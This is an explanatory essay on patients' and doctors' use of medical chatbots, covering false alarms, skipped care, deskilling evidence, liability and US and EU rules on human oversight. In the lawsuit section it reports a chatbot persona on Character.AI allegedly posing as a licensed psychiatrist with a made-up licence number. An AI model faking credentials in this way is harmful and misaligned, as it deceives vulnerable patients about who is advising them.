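The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT ten years of data from an Apple Watch. The reply about his heart was so alarming that he went to a cardiologist, who found nothing wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research who describes himself as an AI optimist, reviewed the data and called the warning "baseless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI isn’t ready to be your doctor yet*. He also thought a health grade from Claude was dubious. Both chatbots now have newer models.

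When a patient brings in a chatbot's warning based on smartwatch data, a doctor who only says to ignore it leaves the patient to choose between two confident opinions. It's better to explain what the warning was based on and what it left out. A watch can record pulse and daily activity in detail, but it can't measure cholesterol or take a family history. The doctor can check those, then tell the patient which symptoms would be a reason to come back.

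Fowler's false alarm caused some worry, but it also led to an appointment with a cardiologist who could correct it. False reassurance keeps people at home. A lawsuit in Florida alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed a man's treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors in ordinary clinics will therefore tend to see chatbots' false alarms and miss many of their false reassurances, which will skew their impression of how chatbots fail. Emergency departments could partly correct for this by asking patients who arrive late whether a chatbot had told them to wait.

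### Prompts and traffic lights

Doctors can also advise people before they open a chatbot. In May 2026 the American Medical Association (2026) published five prompts for patients. They ask a chatbot to:

- list common causes of a symptom, how they differ and what details would narrow them down
- explain a medical term or instruction in simple words
- say what someone of the patient's age, sex and lifestyle needs to know
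- compare the treatments for a diagnosis, with their benefits and risks
- suggest questions for the doctor

The first prompt could have helped the headache patient a lot, because a chatbot that lists the details that distinguish a migraine from a bleed should mention how fast the pain came on. The association also warns people never to use AI in an emergency. This warning has the same weakness as OpenAI's warning about urgent symptoms, because patients may not know they are having an emergency.

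Rodman sorts the questions patients might ask a chatbot into green, yellow and red. Green questions, such as what hypertension is or what a note in the medical record means, are safe to ask without involving a doctor. Questions about new symptoms are yellow. Patients can explore them with a chatbot, but only as a first step before talking to a professional. Red questions are about personal treatment, such as whether to take a particular drug, and Rodman tells patients not to ask a chatbot these.

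Rodman's advice for yellow questions is especially good. Instead of typing a list of symptoms, the patient writes that they have a new headache and adds, "Can you interview me like you're a doctor". The chatbot then asks for the missing facts. The red category is harder to defend by pointing to gaps in chatbots' medical knowledge, because the best models scored higher than generalist doctors on the safety of their treatment advice in the NOHARM benchmark. But those models had a doctor's written account of the case. Caution is still reasonable because a patient at home may not mention the kidney disease that makes a drug dangerous.

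Neither the American Medical Association nor Harvard Health reports testing whether its guidance changes what patients do. The Oxford trial gives reasons to expect a partial benefit. An interview might have recovered the facts that volunteers left out, but a better opening prompt wouldn't have helped those who saw a correct suggestion and then chose something else. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by repeating the trial and giving Rodman's sentence to only one of two groups.

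The patient advocate Dave deBronkart told Scientific American that "the remedy is not to keep people ignorant" but to teach them to use chatbots better. That seems right, but a frightened person with a terrible headache may not remember a recommended prompt. Companies could make their chatbots interview people about new symptoms by default, which would also help people who have never heard of the prompt. Doctors who want to improve the public's use of chatbots might do more good by pressing companies for this change than by handing out leaflets.

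Doctors can also report dangerous answers. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful or inaccurate output by email, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. A report is more useful if it includes the conversation (with the patient's permission), the date, the model and what happened afterwards, because the company can then turn it into a test case. But doctors can't make the company act on a report, and professional bodies can't either. The Texas Medical Association adopted a policy in 2026 against AI as an independent diagnostic or prescribing tool, which may influence lawmakers but doesn't bind OpenAI or anyone using a chatbot at home.

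### Do people skip care because of a chatbot?

Some patients skip a visit because of what a chatbot told them, although the surveys don't measure how often this harms them. Among recent users, 14% said they had skipped one. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* shows that the question was whether they didn't see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information from AI. A chatbot therefore replaced these visits, at least as the patients remember it.

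KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March. Among those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 42% didn't follow up with a doctor. This figure is higher than the 14% but is weaker evidence of skipped care, because it includes people who looked up a general fact and never needed an appointment. Younger users were less likely to follow up. Of all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had used it without following up, which is nearly six in ten of the users in that age group.

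Either survey would record the same answer from someone who skipped a visit about a cold, which saved both patient and clinic time, as from someone who skipped a visit about a brain bleed. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to link chatbot conversations to medical records and see who later became seriously ill.

### What would the patient do instead?

Comparing a chatbot with a good doctor is unfair when the patient can't get a doctor. Dale notes that a new patient can wait weeks or months for a primary care appointment. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week, and who uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether a problem is worth taking time off for. KFF asked people who had used AI for health in the past year about their major reasons:

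| Major reason for using AI | All users | Under 30 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regular provider, or couldn't get an appointment | 18% | 38% | 6% |
| Couldn't afford a provider | 19% | 29% | 12% |

Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between young and old is very large. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), argues that people rely on chatbots because access to care is failing, rather than because they like the technology. That explanation fits many younger and poorer users, but it fits the whole group less well, because 65% gave wanting a quick answer as a major reason.

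In the West Health and Gallup survey, 21% of recent users turned to AI because they had felt dismissed by a provider, according to eMarketer's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist*. Telling these users to ask their doctor instead won't help much.

The access argument is strong, but "a chatbot or nothing" overstates it, because anyone who can open ChatGPT can also open a search engine. The argument depends on how much today's chatbots improve on a search. The Oxford and LungDiag trials gave conflicting results on which helps people more, but newer models are better at triage, so a real advantage is plausible.

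A chatbot also can't supply the care it recommends. Someone who correctly learns that they need a scan still has to wait for one, and adds to the queue. The journalist Christina Farr raised this problem with Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, at a conference in November (Deans (2026), in *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*). Mohiuddin replied that a health assistant should help people work out whether they need to be seen in person, by whom, and at what likely cost. That would require insurers and hospitals to share their information and keep it current. Deans adds that a health system can't judge such a tool by counting referrals alone. It also has to know whether patients reached the right service and how long that took.

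Telling a patient with a three-month wait not to use chatbots is poor advice. A doctor could recommend Rodman's interview prompt and name the few symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache or crushing chest pain, for which the patient should call an ambulance before consulting anything. Doctors can also remove some of the reasons people turn to chatbots. In KFF's poll, 28% of users said a major reason was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. A sentence from the doctor alongside the result would answer many of the patient's questions about it.

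## Will doctors stay skilled enough to oversee?

A doctor who reads the headache patient's chat will notice the missing question about onset only if they know to look for it. Doctors learn this by taking histories themselves and finding out when they got one wrong. If a chatbot takes the histories and drafts the diagnoses, doctors get less of that practice, so relying on the tool could weaken the skill they need to check it.

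BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) describes a primary care programme already running at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, in which an AI agent collects the patient's history, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and sends the doctor a summary. The doctor still talks to the patient, but starts from the AI's account and suggestions.

Cottingham's *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* defines three problems that educators distinguish. Deskilling is losing an ability through reliance on a tool. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the ability because the tool supplied the answers during training. Mis-skilling is learning the tool's mistakes as if they were correct. A senior doctor who stops asking about onset has deskilled, and a trainee who has only read patient histories taken by chatbots may never have learned to ask. A trainee who learns from a faulty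 chatbot to treat a bad headache and stiff neck with a dark room and painkillers is mis-skilled, and may be quite confident in that treatment.

Skill can make a large difference to oversight. VietNamNet's *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* reports an experiment in which doctors read mammograms with wrong suggestions from a simulated AI. The least experienced doctors read 20% of them correctly, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%. If doctors reviewing a chatbot's drafts caught errors at those rates, and each group introduced errors into 5% of the good drafts, review by the most experienced would reduce errors overall if the chatbot was wrong more than about 10% of the time. Review by the least experienced would help only if it was wrong more than 20% of the time.

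In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% of doctors were concerned about skill loss, particularly those with ten years or less in practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports another US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures reflect opinions about a risk and don't measure anyone's skill.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

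The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the tool switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and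 had 28 years' experience on average.

Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A drop of that size in three months, among doctors this experienced, would be alarming if the tool caused it, but there are other possible causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at about the same time, in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers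 had no data on how long doctors spent looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that the time spent looking could significantly affect the results.

In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopy patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that in earlier trials, deskilling may have made AI look better than it is by lowering the results of doctors who worked without it. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection both with and without AI, and seems at least as likely an explanation.

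About two thirds of the drop came from five of the 19 doctors. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, didn't change.

### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, a design better suited to finding lasting effects. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

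| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after losing the tool. However, three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven were still learning over those two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

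*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, provides similar evidence. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found that adenoma detection without AI did not decline. But the study covered a single hospital, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

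Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. When the researchers measured their performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish drop could therefore be a temporary lapse in attention that ends when doctors stop using the tool. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because a doctor who reviews a chatbot's drafts works with the chatbot every day.

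*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) more bluntly describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, an analogy with aviation and some small or correlational findings. That seems right. Deskilling is plausible, but the six-point drop shouldn't be treated as an established effect of using AI.

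### From finding polyps to checking a chatbot

Colonoscopy is also quite different from reviewing a chatbot's draft. The colonoscopy tool draws a box around part of a video image, so a doctor who relies on it may stop searching the rest of the screen. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when such a tool was on. A doctor who reviews the headache draft has to think of a question the draft leaves out, and weigh a rare, dangerous cause against a common, harmless one. Attention might recover within a day of switching the tool off, while knowledge of headaches would probably fade more slowly and take longer to rebuild.

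Chatbots could also be worse for doctors' skills than the colonoscopy tool because they take over more of the work. The Polish doctors still steered the camera, looked at the bowel and decided what to remove, while a clinic's chatbot does the interview and the first round of diagnosis. But a chatbot explains its reasoning, and a doctor who reads twenty good explanations a day might learn from them.

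Automated readings of electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) are a somewhat closer comparison, because the machine proposes an interpretation for the doctor to confirm. A *Lancet* essay excerpted in HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025) says there is evidence of skill loss there too. The most useful study would test doctors' unaided diagnosis before and after several months of working with a chatbot.

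### Trainees who use language models

Research on students and trainees is more relevant to chatbots, but most of it measures how people perform with the tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each worked through three cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o got the diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those with ordinary resources, and they also did better than the model alone. But they may still do no better than the other students when they don't have ChatGPT.

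*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies that seem to disagree. In one, Teng and colleagues gave 25 exam-style cases to 111 students who hadn't yet started clinical work. Some worked alone, some got correct explanations from a language model, and some got explanations that were plausible but wrong. The correct explanations didn't improve students' accuracy, and the wrong ones lowered it. Students given either kind were more confident, and those given wrong explanations tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right. This is especially worrying for trainees, because doubt prompts them to phone a senior colleague.

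Xin and colleagues surveyed 372 senior students over 12 months of hospital placements, where they used AI under supervision. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported understanding AI better, and those who reported better understanding tended to score higher on critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active use may explain why these results differ from Teng's. They may be right, but the students rated their own thinking, and students overconfident about AI could give the same answers. The study also covered image readers and alerts in medical records rather than chatbots.

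Combining more studies doesn't settle whether AI helps or harms students' clinical skills. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled nine trials of language models as personal learning aids, with 609 students. The average effect on clinical skills was 0.49, a medium-sized benefit, but the plausible range for that average started at zero. The plausible range for a new trial's result ran from a large harm (−0.93) to a very large benefit (1.90).

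The most relevant result for oversight may come from programming, where debugging is the equivalent of reviewing a draft. *Brainrot* (2026) describes research in which people with access to generative AI understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively.

Mis-skilling has had less attention. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians and judged whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Warning them that AI makes mistakes reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. Such a warning is easy to give, but the students were judging samples by the balance of dark and light cells, which is very different from diagnosing a headache.

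### Ways to keep the skill

The most common advice is to "do the work first, consult AI second," as the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus puts it in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, published by the AAMC, the association of US medical schools. Some trainees seem to do this without being told. German trainee GPs interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically worked out their own view and then used a language model to check it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," though people aren't always good judges of what persuades them.

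Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore wants to build the habit into training. According to Cottingham, Liu's team wants students to show that they can reason alone before they use AI as a clinical tool. They would then practise finding and correcting its errors, and only later learn when to rely on it. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* summarises DEFT-AI, a framework for doctors who supervise trainees. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on using AI.

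The evidence for these remedies is thin:

| Remedy | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| Judge the case first, then consult the chatbot | Trials have measured accuracy with the tool, but not whether doctors keep their skills. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a teaching pilot, students ranked diagnoses before and after seeing a chatbot's help. |
| Practise without the tool | Airline pilots do this in simulators. The colonoscopy studies give only indirect evidence for doctors. |
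| Find planted errors | Researchers have mostly planted errors to measure automation bias, not to train people out of it. |
| Warn people that AI makes mistakes | The tissue-sample experiment found a benefit. |

VietNamNet reports that no clinical trial has found a strategy that prevents deskilling. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) says hospitals are nonetheless adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. This is reasonable as long as somebody checks whether the safeguards work.

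Practicing without the tool may not be enough to keep doctors skilled. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more unaided practice than a busy clinic is likely to schedule. If the drop was real deskilling, that practice didn't prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed.

Planted errors could supply that feedback. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMC that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users, much as airlines test pilots every six months. A clinic could slip a few faulty drafts into a doctor's review queue, block them from reaching patients, and tell the doctor afterwards which ones they had approved. This would train doctors and measure how many errors they catch. One session is unlikely to be enough, since the 20-hour AI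 course that the doctors in Pakistan took didn't fully protect them from planted errors.

### Skills that doctors could let go

Wachter also doubts that deskilling is always a problem. He can no longer read a map and thinks that's fine. The surgeon Nabil Chehade gives a medical example in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026). He used to worry that younger surgeons, trained to operate through small incisions, wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over 15 or 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

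This is a good argument for letting doctors lose some skills. If a chatbot reliably recalls drug doses and the rare causes of a rash, doctors can stop memorising them, and they already look many of them up. But a doctor who approves the headache draft and never hears from the patient again can't see whether the advice worked, as Chehade's surgeons could with the new method.

Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, makes a further objection in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. An algorithm reflects the time when its developers trained it, and its performance can get worse as the world changes, so people have to keep supervising it. Doctors who lost their skills would still have to do this, unlike drivers who forget how to read a map and rely on satellite navigation.

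*The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, argues that the doctor's mental work shifts to gathering the facts, summarising the case for the model and understanding its limits. To supervise the model in the case of the headache patient, the doctor needs to know that speed of onset matters, test whether the neck is stiff, and recognise someone who looks seriously ill. A doctor can look up the less common causes of a headache, but has no reason to do so without already knowing that speed of onset matters.

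The answer also depends on the form of oversight. Reviewing drafts uses diagnostic reasoning on every case, the skill a chatbot is most likely to displace. Monitoring needs less of it when outcomes are available. If a chatbot tells a patient to go to bed and a scan the next day shows a brain bleed, a doctor can see the error without being the better diagnostician. Auditing transcripts still takes clinical judgement, but a hospital could maintain that in a small group of doctors, through regular unaided cases and feedback, instead of trying to preserve every skill in everyone. Control requires understanding the evidence well enough to restrict the system, and a plan for when it is switched off that includes someone who can still take a history.

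## Who is responsible when the advice does harm?

A doctor can be legally responsible for a chatbot's mistakes even after losing the skill to catch them. A patient harmed by bad medical advice can seek compensation in two main ways. In a negligence claim, the patient must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm. In a product liability claim against whoever made or sold a defective product, the patient must show that the defect caused the harm, but often doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

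Few countries have settled how these rules apply to medical AI. A World Health Organization survey of Europe, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, found that only four countries had standards for who is responsible when an AI system makes an error. The US has no national approach. Ordinary legal principles still give a fair idea of how a US court would treat the headache patient's case, though details vary by state.

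### One wrong answer in three settings

Suppose the patient has a brain bleed, the chatbot recommends rest in a dark room, and the patient follows the advice. A second bleed causes lasting brain damage.

In the clinic, a doctor approved that reply before it went out and so adopted it as their own advice. The court would therefore ask what a reasonable doctor would have done with the same information, and a reasonable doctor would have asked how the headache began. The doctor's position is worse if the note had "N/A" next to "onset". It's no defence that software wrote the draft, just as it would be no defence if a junior colleague had.

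The clinic could be liable too, both as the doctor's employer and for its own decisions. If the second bleed happened on Sunday night and the doctor approved the draft on Monday morning, the approval didn't cause the harm. The patient would have a better claim against the clinic for letting reports of severe headaches wait in a queue.

The patient could also argue that a chatbot is defectively designed if it doesn't ask about the onset of a severe headache, since this would be easy to fix. The developer would reply that it sold a drafting tool to professionals whose job was to check the drafts. Drug companies have long made a similar argument in US courts. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a company that properly warns the prescribing doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient.

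This defence has already worked for a developer of medical software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

When a doctor consults the chatbot and then advises the patient, responsibility depends largely on what the doctor typed. A doctor who left out that the headache came on suddenly will struggle to blame the chatbot for suggesting migraine. If the doctor included it and the chatbot still suggested migraine, the patient has a better claim against the developer. But the doctor knew the most important fact and sent the patient home anyway, which is also hard to defend.

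A patient who uses a consumer chatbot has no doctor to sue, so the claim has to be against the company. The company can argue that a chatbot isn't a product, that it told users in its terms not to rely on the chatbot for diagnosis, and that the patient would have stayed at home anyway. The last argument could be strong, because the Oxford volunteers who used a search engine also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. But the patient has a written record of exactly what the chatbot advised, which most patients don't have after talking to a doctor.

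| | Who is most exposed | Their best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor approved the answer | The doctor and the clinic | The harm happened before the approval, or a reasonable doctor would have approved it too |
| Doctor acted on the answer | The doctor | The advice was reasonable given what the patient reported |
| Patient got the answer directly | The company | The patient would have stayed at home anyway |

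### Two cases against chatbot companies

Cases about consumers' use of chatbots are now reaching the courts. In 2026 a 55-year-old American pastor sued OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*, he alleges that ChatGPT "repeatedly and insistently" misdiagnosed his symptoms and brought him close to death. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT isn't a doctor and should never replace medical care. To win, the pastor would probably have to show what he typed, what a better chatbot would have replied, and that this reply would have led him to get treatment sooner.

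Courts may be becoming more willing to treat chatbots as products, which would make product liability claims easier to bring. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character.AI, a platform on which users create chatbot characters. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the point.

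Pennsylvania has taken a different approach with the same company. In May 2026 the state sued it, accusing it of breaking the law on who may practise medicine. The state alleges that a character called "Emilie" claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number, and offered to assess whether medication could help a depressed patient (Athni, 2026, *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*). The suit is against the company, not the user who created the character.

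The statute lets Pennsylvania seek a court order against the unlawful practice of medicine without showing that anyone was hurt. That makes it faster than a negligence suit, but it's aimed at false credentials. The headache reply didn't claim to come from a doctor, so a win for Pennsylvania might do little for that patient. The case was still pending in late June, when Athni described it as an early test of whether licensing law can cover chatbots. Utah avoided the question for Doctronic by waiving its rules.

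### Blamed for following, blamed for refusing

A doctor who uses a chatbot can get into trouble in two opposite ways:

| | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | No harm from the advice | The doctor should have checked |
| Doctor rejected it | The doctor ignored a correct warning | Harm avoided, and probably nobody notices |

Both kinds of mistake were common in the dermatology study, and in a clinic the software may leave a record of them. Before chatbots, a doctor who didn't think of a brain bleed left no evidence that anybody had suggested one. Now a lawyer may be able to show the jury a timestamped message in which the chatbot recommended a scan. The opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review proposes that doctors record a brief reason whenever they override an AI tool. Such a note would help the doctor in court if the reason was good, but could hurt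 the doctor's case if it was hurried.

The standard of care may shift, because it depends partly on what other doctors do. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026) cites surveys showing that roughly half of US physicians use OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that answers clinical questions. If using such tools becomes routine, a patient's lawyer could argue that a reasonable doctor would have used one.

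*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how ordinary people judge doctors in these situations. In the study, 2,000 US adults read a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

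A later experiment is closer to the headache case. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed story, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if told that the AI often raised false alarms.

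The participants read a short account of a case on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and see the patient. The radiology result concerns software that reads images, and jurors might view a chatbot's written advice differently. Still, both experiments suggest that jurors can blame a doctor less for agreeing with an AI and more for disagreeing with it.

If doctors approve nearly everything because disagreeing with the tool looks bad in court, their review will add little except delay. Showing jurors how often the tool raises false alarms is a promising remedy, but only if someone has measured that rate.

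### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person absorbs the blame and protects the system. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and paid less attention to how the control systems had confused them.

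A doctor who approves chatbot drafts could easily end up in this position. Suppose a clinic gives one doctor 200 drafts a day, and 2% of them contain a serious error. If the doctor catches a third of the errors, as the doctors in the Baltimore–Washington experiment did, two or three bad answers go out every day, or about 13 in a five-day week. They go out under the doctor's name, even though management chose the chatbot and the size of the queue, and the developer chose how the model behaves.

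The Alabama case shows how a contract can produce the same result. A clause that leaves the final decision to the doctor can move the legal risk to a doctor who may not be able to see why the software reached its conclusion, even though the clause sounds like respect for medical judgement. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post from the consultancy Cognizant, similarly argues that clinicians remain professionally responsible for the decision, but that it is hard to hold them accountable for defects deep inside a system unless they can see how confident it is.

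Elish's criticism doesn't apply to every reviewer. A doctor who reviews ten drafts an hour and has the full transcript and a phone can find out how the headache began. Blaming that doctor for not asking seems fair, and the prospect of blame might make them more careful. That prospect can't do much for a doctor with twenty seconds per draft, who could only be more careful by refusing to do the job as designed.

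The licensing boards have mostly put responsibility on the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2024), which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, published guidance stating that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (quoted in JD Supra) and should answer for any harm. Boards should consider the context and apply more scrutiny to tools that come closer to practising medicine. Law360 reported that doctors remain responsible even if their hospital or another employer supplied the AI. This is hard to defend when the doctor had no say in the purchase.

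### The FDA's test

Several laws give companies or clinics a reason to put a doctor in the loop. The most important in the US concerns what counts as a medical device. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate certain software that supports clinicians' decisions. The software has to meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices and laboratory tests.
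- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer doesn't intend them to rely primarily on it.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that software meet the fourth by explaining the data and logic behind its advice and pointing out missing information. Displaying "onset not recorded" beside the diagnosis would help with the headache patient. The guidance is stricter about urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time to check the basis for the software's advice. A tool that advises emergency doctors on possible brain bleeds could therefore still count as a device.

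The test is whether a doctor could review the recommendation. It doesn't require evidence that doctors do review it, or that they catch errors when they try. A developer could try to meet the test by displaying sources, but the dermatology study suggests that citations can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Cognizant gives an example of what can go wrong without FDA review. Hospitals deployed a widely used model from the records company Epic as decision support, without FDA clearance. The model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

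The exemption covers only software for professionals, but consumer chatbots can also fall outside the FDA's rules, because whether software is a device depends largely on the use its maker intends. OpenAI describes its health features as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps to keep them outside those rules, whatever people ask. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, said in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026) that no federal regulator reviews the vast majority of medical AI. He thought the need for regulation was clearest for chatbots that deal directly with consumers, because hospitals don't check those either.

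Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* points out that the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. One set of authorities decides whether the tool may be sold, and another decides whether the doctor used it properly. Neither is responsible for checking that the doctor has enough time to review the tool's drafts.

### California's two laws

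California law gives clinics and doctors' offices an incentive to have professionals review AI messages. Under AB 3030, in force since January 2025, those that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. They can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified health professional reads and reviews the message first.

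This gives clinics a modest reason to have a doctor read the drafts, but it could leave patients worse off. A message that a doctor skimmed for ten seconds can reach the patient with no sign that software wrote it, and the patient may trust it more as a result. UC San Diego Health is more honest than the law requires, because its default wording mentions both the software and the doctor who reviewed the reply.

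AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from using titles such as MD or RN and from falsely implying that a licensed clinician is giving the advice. The professional licensing boards can enforce it. The law would clearly cover a character like Emilie, but a chatbot that is not presented as a doctor can give dangerous advice without breaking it.

Other states have passed similar laws. Athni mentions Oregon, which reserves the title of nurse for humans, and Texas, which has rules on disclosing the use of AI in diagnosis and treatment. The federal government may challenge such laws. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to contest state AI laws the White House considers too burdensome.

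### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is more demanding about who oversees AI. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Hospitals and clinics that use such a system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains these duties for hospitals. Breaking them can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

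A doctor who must approve 200 drafts a day and can't slow the queue or take headaches off the chatbot's list arguably lacks the required "authority." To comply, a clinic would have to give its reviewer some control, which would address part of Elish's criticism.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, the date Dennstädt and colleagues use. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these duties. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. Many diagnostic chatbots would belong to the second group. The delay may be useful, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU survey felt ready.

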